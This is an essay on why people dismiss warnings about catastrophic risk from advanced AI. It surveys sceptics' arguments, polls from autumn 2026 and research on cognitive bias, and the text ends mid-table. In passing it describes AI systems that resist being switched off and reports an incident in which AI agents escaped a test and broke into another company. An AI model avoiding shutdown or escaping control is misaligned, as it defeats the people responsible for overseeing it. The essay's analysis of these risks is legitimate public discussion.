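# Why People Dismiss the Risks of Advanced AI, and the Case for Working on Safety During Development

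## The warnings, and what counts as dismissing them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or planning a route. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, whether or not such systems exist yet. For as long as electronic computers have existed, some scientists have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The most severe warnings are about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who hear these warnings set them aside, some with serious arguments.

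The fear has two sources. People could misuse a very capable system, for instance to design a weapon, or the system itself could pursue the wrong goal. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than by writing a goal into it, so the system may end up pursuing something they didn't intend. In a weak system, that is a nuisance. A system that plans better than its supervisors could be hard to stop, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off before it achieves that goal.

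Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is part of safety work, the research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including keeping them under human control. Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. Safety work and capability work overlap, because teaching a system to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

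### From Turing to 2026

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960, Norbert Wiener raised the problem of machines with badly chosen purposes. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same again. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

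The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. He also held that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. The paperclip machine would destroy people without malice, because they were in its way.

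In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies. Schneier on Security (2023), in a critical description of the people who give such warnings, remarked that the warnings sound like science fiction but are sincere.

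By 2026, the warnings were coming from the people building AI. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work within AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone.

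### A message from the aliens

In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned about the public's reaction to advanced AI as much as about its danger. Their article appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May, while *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. The headline included the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" The four wrote that such films tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history" (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014).

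Hawking and colleagues wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control it. Militaries, they noted, were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and dislocation. Further ahead, they saw no fundamental limit to what AI could achieve, since no physical law prevents particles from being arranged into something that computes better than a human brain. They also cited Good's idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design.

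"Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" imagines a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades. Would we just answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on"? Probably not, the article says, but this is more or less what was happening with AI. It names only four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem. It gives no probability of disaster and no date, but asks for work on the risks.

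The alien comparison shows why not knowing what form advanced AI will take is a poor excuse for not preparing, since nobody would refuse to prepare for aliens because we don't know what they look like. But if aliens sent us a message, we would know that they were coming and roughly when. In 2014 nobody had comparable evidence about AI, and sceptics disputed both whether it would arrive and when. The comparison also leaves out that people build AI, which gives them more influence over the outcome than they would have over an approaching fleet and, if anything, less excuse for doing nothing.

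The press covered the op-ed. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* welcomed the publicity from so famous a scientist, and Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* summarised the op-ed for engineers. In The Atlantic the same month, James Hamblin observed that eminent scientists were warning of threats to human life and that most people did not care. His headline, "But What Would the End of Humanity Mean for Me?", reads like a reader's reply. On that account, people ignored the warnings despite the publicity because they judge a threat by its effect on their own lives, and human extinction does not seem like any one person's problem. This was a journalist's impression, and opinion polls give a more complicated picture.

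Nine years later, Tegmark (2023) thought little had changed. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, he compared the danger to an asteroid heading for Earth and complained of denial, mockery and resignation.

### Four ways to set a risk aside

Dismissal means setting a risk aside without acting on it. It takes four main forms: disbelieving the risk, postponing action, giving it low priority, and attacking those who warn of it. Each resembles a kind of reasoned disagreement, but a person who disagrees for a reason relies on a claim that others can examine, and would have to reconsider if that claim turned out to be false.

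Disbelief is the view that an AI catastrophe cannot happen. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, wrote of the doomsday scenarios that "they can be dismissed as extremely implausible". He argued that they require a machine so unstable that it could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such objections, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that a machine competently pursuing the wrong goal would be perfectly stable. Either side could be wrong in this dispute about how intelligent systems work, but someone who repeats Loosemore's conclusion without his argument is not taking part in it.

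Postponement is the view that the risk may be real but work on it can wait. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, quotes a leading researcher who doesn't worry "for the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". Russell replied that the world is already spending heavily on the trip, with no thought for what the passengers will breathe. The computer scientist Michael Littman gave a reasoned argument for waiting. He likened designing specific protections now to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars", because a protection has to fit the thing it protects. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, made much the same point to Tegmark, who told IEEE Spectrum that not knowing what will go wrong is no reason not to think about it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy believe that the many existing publications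 on AI safety refute Littman. Those publications show that people can write about AI safety now, but not that the protections they propose will fit future systems, which can't be known until those systems exist.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gives the bluntest example of low priority, the view that other things matter more. "This business about saving all of future humanity is a cop-out," he told an audience in Zagreb in 2016, in a talk that Boing Boing (2016) excerpted. He said that California, where he lived, had the highest poverty rate in the United States, and that a rich industry there was doing nothing for the poor around it. He also distrusts the arithmetic in which an astronomical number of future lives, multiplied by a tiny probability, outweighs every present problem. That is a good objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't work against someone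 who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. A sceptic has to dispute that estimate instead.

Lastly, people attack those who give the warnings. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft, told The New Yorker that the debate about machine intelligence "is really about religion". In a passage from the same Zagreb talk, reprinted by (Roughly) Daily, Cegłowski imagines people in robes and beads, with a remote compound and irrefutable arguments, and says that everything in your experience tells you "you're dealing with a cult".

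Listeners who cannot check an argument may reasonably ask who is making it, but those who can check it stop too early if they judge only the speaker. Cegłowski knew this. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of his talk, opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire, and who did calculations to find out. He calls their concern legitimate.

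Critics often combine mockery and argument in the same piece. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares a conference on the dangers of advanced AI to a church service for someone else's faith. He then calls the people there well-meaning experts and gives reasons for doubting them that don't depend on the comparison. One is that observers mistake more plausible sentences for better reasoning.

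### Causes and reasons

Lanier's remark, if true, explains why some people believe in the danger, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. A salary, a fright or a film seen as a teenager can cause a belief, but a reason for the belief has to bear on its truth. In 1950 Turing described an objection to thinking machines that confuses the two, which he called "Heads in the Sand": the consequences would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that machines cannot think. Dread may well produce that belief, but it doesn't support it. Concluding that machines would think because people dreaded it would be the same mistake. Turing did not think the objection substantial enough to need refuting.

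A person's reasons for making a claim do matter when their word is the only evidence. Suppose an executive would call his product safe whether or not it was. His statement is then equally likely in both cases, so it gives no information about the product's safety. Learning about his bonus is a reason to ignore the statement, so a listener who put the chance of danger at 20 per cent before he spoke should keep it there rather than raise it to 60.

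*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) repeatedly mixes answers to objections with explanations of why people raise them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, begins with the people who object. He says that some lack training in the subject, while others are experts in building AI, which does not make them experts in its safety. Others have not read the literature or have livelihoods that depend on unhindered development. He also cites optimism bias, confirmation bias and a suggestion from the risk researcher Seth Baum that machines able to outperform people threaten our sense of self-worth. He then sorts more than thirty objections into six groups and answers most of them in a few lines. This is the useful part, and readers can judge each answer separately.

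All of that could be true and advanced AI could still turn out harmless. In Yampolskiy's own comparison, tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. We know from studies of smokers that this was wrong, and the companies' financial interest only explains why they kept making that claim.

Alarm about AI can be explained in the same way. An essay for Just Tech places the fear of AI in a long apocalyptic tradition and points to a list of more than 200 predicted ends of the world. Salvaggio thinks lawmakers find the warnings persuasive because decades of science fiction prepared them. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, as a safety researcher, he would gain if the field flourished. Neither these explanations for alarm nor a sceptic's stock options show whether the danger is real.

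Defining denial is also difficult. Yampolskiy adapts the vocabulary of climate change denial and defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He mainly means the consensus of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they already take the risk seriously. When sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that voting does not decide facts. That is fair, but agreement within the safety community does not decide them either. Even an essay on Edge that urges preparation says people are "nowhere near consensus" on whether superhuman AI will arrive within our lifetimes, or on whether to work for or against it. Yampolskiy partly concedes the point by reserving "denial" for risks from existing systems. He accepts that "skepticism" is the fairer word for future ones, because the evidence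 is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. The climate comparison is weaker here, since climate scientists had a long record of measurements when they began to speak of deniers.

He also argues that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against the sceptics. Cegłowski distrusted this arithmetic, and on this point he is right, because by the same reasoning we would have to act on any catastrophe anyone can imagine.

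In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy instead call someone a denialist for dismissing the danger and a sceptic for admitting some risk but doubting its extent. This distinction is better because it depends on what a person claims, not on whom they contradict. But they then sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so readers are told that an argument is an illusion before they learn what it is. They also set out to reveal the critics' motivations, but later rightly write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda.

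Critics have objected to the label "denialism" itself, in a related dispute over whether AI progress is real and lasting. Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, argued in "The rise of AI denialism" that society was in the first stage of grief over losing its cognitive supremacy. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) replied that the word is a way to dismiss critics out of hand. She rejects both the story of AI as saviour and the story of AI as destroyer, and wants attention on the harms of making and using present systems. But she dismisses her own opponents in the same way, with her many remarks about "tech bros" and their cash.

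Richard Stevens made the logical point more exactly in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, 2026). He distinguishes denialism, the rejection of established facts, from denial, an ordinary way of coping with bad news, and accuses Rosenberg of conflating the two. He writes that calling critics denialists prejudices readers against them without addressing their views, a tactic known as poisoning the well. The label also presupposes that the facts are established. That criticism also holds against Yampolskiy's definition, since the two sides disagree about whether doubt about AI risk is "unwarranted", but it doesn't affect his answers to the individual objections.

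Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute and has written in favour of intelligent design. Yampolskiy suggests that people who doubt the theory of evolution are also more likely to doubt AI risk. That may be true, but Stevens is still right about the word.

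## What the public says, and how much it weighs

James Hamblin's impression in 2014 was that most people did not care about the warnings, but by the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters they did. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. That does not look like public disbelief. But people can tell a pollster they are worried and still do nothing about it, just as many people who worry about dying without a will never write one.

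Polls about AI risk can measure four things, which news reports often mix up. Concern is how troubled people say they are. Estimated probability is how likely they think a catastrophe is, and it can be low even when concern is high. A parent may dread a kidnapping while knowing it almost certainly won't happen. Salience is how much the issue affects people's thoughts, votes and actions, as distinct from what they say when a pollster raises it. Support for a policy with stated trade-offs is what people say they would give up to reduce the risk.

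### The polls of autumn 2026

These polls followed an eventful summer. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. In September, Amodei and Altman called for slower development and Coxon resigned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

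Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is made up of 38 per cent who were very concerned and 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. The pollsters also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News and the polling company YouGov questioned 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but more worried about misuse. So a good part of the concern about human survival may be concern about how other people will use AI, and those who have it do not necessarily accept the argument about machines with the wrong goals.

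The best figures for estimated probability come from an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First ran for Politico, an American news organisation, on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian account of the same poll, adds that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent saw none. The remaining 15 per cent or so did not choose a level.

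Landymore (2026) based the headline of *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on these figures. They show a majority only if we include the 26 per cent who answered "moderate", and a person can see a moderate risk of something happening some day without being terrified. The scale also has no numbers on it, so one respondent might use "moderate" for a 5 per cent risk and another for a 40 per cent risk.

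Most people were willing to accept slower AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Given a choice between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead.

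Support for stopping AI development is less clear. Public First asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is "good enough", and continuing it because advanced AI could bring large benefits. They preferred the pause by 48 per cent to 31. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The pollsters and wording differ, but it seems that many people who prefer a pause to continuing would rather have a slowdown if that were an option. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

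None of this shows that people are willing to sacrifice much. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so they may not see slower development as a sacrifice. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would still support it if it meant a delayed cancer drug or a smaller pension.

### What changed, and when

A pollster can show that opinion has changed only by repeating a question in the same words. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the longest such series. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per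 cent since.

YouGov has asked American adults how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36 per cent of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern about extinction therefore seems to have fallen in the first year and a half after the scientists' statement on extinction.

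Worry about AI ending humanity then rose, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, compares the answers with those from 2023. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), written for the polling company Gallup, reports that worry about jobs also grew.

| Question (United States) | Earlier | Later |
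|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| Workers who fear technology will make their own job obsolete (Saad) | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI has a negative impact on society (The Straits Times) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |
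| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |

Comparing different pollsters gives a much bigger jump, but much of it is probably due to wording. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would "cause the end" of the human race. By the end of September, Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim, and YouGov's question hadn't named AI. When YouGov did ask about AI in September, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned. For the national figure to reach 73 per cent on that question, moderates would have to be far more worried than either group, which is unlikely.

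We can't tell whether the July break-in or the September warnings caused the rise among liberals, because nobody seems to have asked the extinction question just before or just after either one. The closest evidence is from Reuters/Ipsos, which asked a different question. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose by three points between August and September, as the warnings came out, but that is no larger than the poll's margin of error. Quinnipiac asked in March, before both events, and again in September, after both, whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The answers barely changed.

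Party politics had also been changing opinion for some time. Pew found that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in June 2026, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. The rise among liberal Democrats is close to the change YouGov found among liberals on extinction, and it happened before the break-in. President Trump favours fast development and plays down the danger, so people may have been taking sides for or against him. The summer's events may well have added to the concern, but the polls can't show that either of them caused the change.

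### Bigger problems

M. F. Robbins argued in "The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now" that most people have bigger problems. A poll with questions only about AI cannot test that claim, because it doesn't show how AI ranks among people's other worries.

Chapman University in California runs a yearly survey of what Americans fear, and in April 2026 it asked 1,221 adults. The researchers had never asked about AI before, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, so Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) was wrong to present AI as climbing the ranks. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, says 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, almost the same as the 51.8 per cent who feared a loved one falling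 seriously ill. Corrupt officials came first, at 61.1 per cent. The other AI fear in the top ten was harm to the economy. People this afraid of AI do not find it boring, but they fear damage to elections or the economy rather than the end of the world.

The AP-NORC poll, run by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked people to rate the importance of a list of government priorities. Fortune reported the results on 8 October in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. However, respondents could rate everything on the list as important, so the poll doesn't show which priority would decide their vote.

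The midterm elections of 3 November were a better test. CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick the most important issue from a list, and they put the economy first and democracy next, with immigration prominent among Republicans. A list is a weaker measure than an open question, because people can choose only what is on it, but other accounts of the vote agree. *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' win to prices, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran, and neither explanation includes AI.

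AI did reach the ballot in one form, the data centres that house the computers it runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their community, and that more than half called the issue a major factor in their choice, though not the most crucial one. These should not be counted as votes about extinction. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, had already reported in May, before the break-in and the September warnings, that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre, with 48 per cent of all Americans strongly opposed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* mentions worries about local water supplies and electricity prices. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data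 centres and fear of extinction as separate objections to the same industry, which seems right, since a person can oppose a data centre without caring what the AI inside it is learning to do.

Robbins is therefore mostly right about what decides votes. But a family that can't pay its rent has good reason to think about rent, and may still want the government to deal with AI, just as most of us want someone to inspect bridges even though we rarely think about them. People have sensible reasons for paying little attention to AI, but those reasons have no bearing on how large the danger is.

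In the 2024 survey, respondents were also more likely to expect AI to harm society and the economy than their own lives, and 72 per cent were not concerned about losing their job or hours to it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, found the same pattern in North America and Europe, where most people expected AI to increase unemployment but not to replace them. Hamblin's headline question, about what the end of humanity would mean "for me", still fits these findings. A growing number of workers fear for their own jobs, which suggests that worries about pay may draw more public attention to AI than worries about extinction.

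How much the public cares about an issue can also change suddenly. In a discussion of a voter poll by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs wondered what would make the public care more about AI, and worried that it would take a crisis. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared it to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular beforehand, but the polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a real event, yet prices still decided the midterms. Perhaps the public will care more only after a disaster that harms ordinary people.

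### Other countries

Public First questioned 12,407 adults in six countries for Politico. 72news.ru gives figures that presumably show support for a pause, with Britain at 50.8 per cent, Canada at 50.2, France at 48.3, the United States at 47.7 and Germany at 45.1. The site describes them as the share who see a danger in uncontrolled development, but the American figure matches the share that backed a pause. Spain was the least worried, and 39.8 per cent of Spaniards wanted development to continue. Apart from Spain, the countries are close. American party politics may explain who worries in the United States, but it can hardly explain why Canadians and the French gave nearly the same answer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the September warnings.

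In an online poll of 1,800 adults in Russia on 3–6 November 2026, the website Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 per cent called the fears definitely justified and 41 per cent more justified than not. The newspaper gives the total as "more than 60 per cent", but the two figures add up to 59. Another 31 per cent thought the fears exaggerated.

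The Russian question is worded better than most because it offers the sceptical answer on equal terms. The poll found about one sceptic for every two believers, which is more scepticism than the American polls found, even though losing control of AI is a milder outcome than extinction. Older Russians were the most worried, with 68 per cent of those over 60 thinking the fears justified, against 49 per cent of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, which makes it harder to argue that either the old or the young are naturally more afraid of AI.

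### How firm the answers are

Some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, a habit known as agreement bias. It matters most for one-sided questions, such as whether respondents support safety standards. A forced choice between two positions avoids it, so the 73 per cent who preferred safety to staying ahead are better evidence than the 86 per cent who supported standards. The 73 per cent may still be too high, because hardly anyone likes to choose against safety.

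YouGov's extinction question has a different fault. Being concerned about "the possibility" of extinction could mean thinking it fairly likely or thinking it would be very bad, and everyone should be concerned in the second sense. On 14 April 2023, eleven days after YouGov found 46 per cent concerned, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults more specific questions. It estimated that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Only 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. Yet 67 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, which is the premise that alarms experts most. The low level of worry therefore did not come from a failure to imagine how capable the technology could become.

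People will also rate almost any catastrophe as possible. When YouGov asked Americans about threats to humanity, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe us out, compared with 70 per cent for nuclear weapons, 67 per cent for world war and 25 per cent for an alien invasion. It is doubtful that a quarter of Americans have a settled view on alien invasion, and some of the answers about AI are probably no more settled.

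The same survey found more concern about AI ending humanity among people who used AI tools often (63 per cent) than among people who never used them (37 per cent). In 2026, Chapman found the reverse for fear of AI harming politics (46 per cent among weekly users and 55 per cent among people who never used it). Opinion may have shifted as more people took up AI, or the questions may measure different fears. These results don't establish whether using AI makes people more or less afraid.

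Many respondents have not thought about the matter, and some admit it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of respondents in the Politico poll did not know whether to pause or continue. The share was 16 per cent among Trump voters and 13 per cent among Harris voters, so it must have been above 22 per cent among everyone else, including non-voters. Several of the autumn polls were online surveys. Pollsters can weight such a sample to match the country by age, sex and region, but they cannot easily correct for people who click through just to finish. Careless clicking distorts rare and extreme answers the most, which is a reason to be careful with the 17 per cent who called our destruction almost certain. That would be about 45 million American adults, and very few of them behave as though they believe it.

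### The dismissal that remains

Even allowing for these weaknesses, most Americans do not dismiss the risk. In the Politico poll, only 22 per cent called it very small or non-existent. About half thought that AI leaders sincerely believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders. Many people evidently distrust the companies but still believe their warnings that the product is dangerous.

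Postponement also has little stated support. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly. About half of Republicans said "too fast", compared with three-quarters of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A sizeable minority may still disbelieve the risks or want to deal with them later, and more of this group is on the right than the left.

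The polls are consistent with only one form of dismissal, which is treating AI risk as a low priority. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill everybody, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He doesn't disbelieve the danger or think it can wait, but he sees no way to act on it. A politician who keeps diesel cheap can ignore him on AI with little risk of losing his vote.

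## How people judge a catastrophe that has never happened

People like Ron Theusch may give AI risk a low priority because they judge dangers with mental shortcuts. These shortcuts work well enough for car crashes and house fires but may fail for an event that nobody has lived through.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes this case at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, but nearly all the evidence in his chapter comes from experiments on other subjects, such as floods, drowned birds and late student theses. He also warned readers not to use research on bias as a substitute for arguing about the facts. Any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble at least one known error, he argued, so critics should first show that an opponent has the facts wrong, because explaining why someone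 holds a belief doesn't show that it is false.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, drew up a shorter list in 2018 for a research agenda on AI safety. Other psychologists had been unable to reproduce the results of many well-known experiments on bias, so he chose effects that had held up and seemed relevant to AI. A prospective co-author had the list removed, fearing that AI researchers knew too little cognitive science to follow it. Critch published it only after the scientists' statement on extinction in 2023.

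### What comes easily to mind

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether an English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most said it was more likely to begin with R, because words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park", but R is more common as the third letter. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar errors in how people judged causes of death. Their subjects thought that murder killed more people than diabetes, and that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between the coverage and people's errors, where 1 would be a perfect match.

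Those correlations are high, but they can't show that the newspapers caused the errors, because editors and readers may find the same deaths striking. Lichtenstein's subjects also overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Guessing towards the middle when unsure would produce that error, but it wouldn't explain why they put murder above diabetes, so availability probably accounts for part of the pattern. Yudkowsky assured readers that the experiments he cited were robust, but he wrote that before the wave of failed replications, and availability is not on Critch's list.

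If people rely on examples, they should underestimate the risk of extinction, because they have no example of it. Yudkowsky compares this to people who live on flood plains. They tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, and many refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised. Dams can raise the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. Similarly, someone who saw OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and then saw life go on as before, might assume the break-in was the worst AI can do. This is a guess based on floods, and no experiment seems to have tested it.

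The nearest evidence on AI comes from a public event at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience's views before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about the danger. The median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Availability would produce that result, because newcomers start with the fewest examples, but so would a good argument. The audience had chosen to attend and started with a median estimate of 50 per cent, so the result may not hold for people who would never go to such a talk.

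Hearing about one AI danger, such as a biased hiring program, may do little to make another, such as extinction, easier to imagine. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports experiments with news headlines and includes an analysis of which questions each person tended to answer similarly. In that analysis, concern about existential risks was separate from concern about immediate ones.

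### Two thousand birds and eight billion people

Insensitivity to scale is the tendency to respond to a large harm much as one would to a small one. In 1993 Desvousges and colleagues told people that birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked what they would pay for nets to prevent it. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88. Limited budgets would keep the offers from rising in proportion to the number of birds, but they hardly rose at all. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that makes them feel.

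The psychologist Paul Slovic calls the same effect "psychic numbing" when the victims are people. Feelings grow much more slowly than the number of deaths, so each further death adds less. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate a plan to buy airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. A plan "saving 150 lives" scored 10.4 on average, and a plan saving 98 per cent of 150 lives scored 13.6, although it would save fewer people. People can't easily judge whether 150 is a lot, but they can see that 98 per cent is close to the maximum. This makes it less clear how the effect applies to extinction, because eight billion deaths is too large a number to feel but is also 100 per cent of everyone alive.

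Critch's list includes insensitivity to scale, which researchers have found in how people value lakes, wilderness areas and human lives. People usually do respond to scale, but weakly. In one study, people were willing to pay about four times as much to avoid a drinking-water risk that was 600 times greater.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see a special loss in extinction. They used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which step is worse, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent or from 80 per cent to everyone. He thought the second step was much worse, because humanity can recover from losing 80 per cent of its people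 but not from losing them all, and he expected most people to disagree.

Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 British adults and then 855 Americans this question, giving different groups different versions. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the second step was worse.

| What participants read about | British adults | American adults |
|---|---|---|
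| People dying | 23% | 19% |
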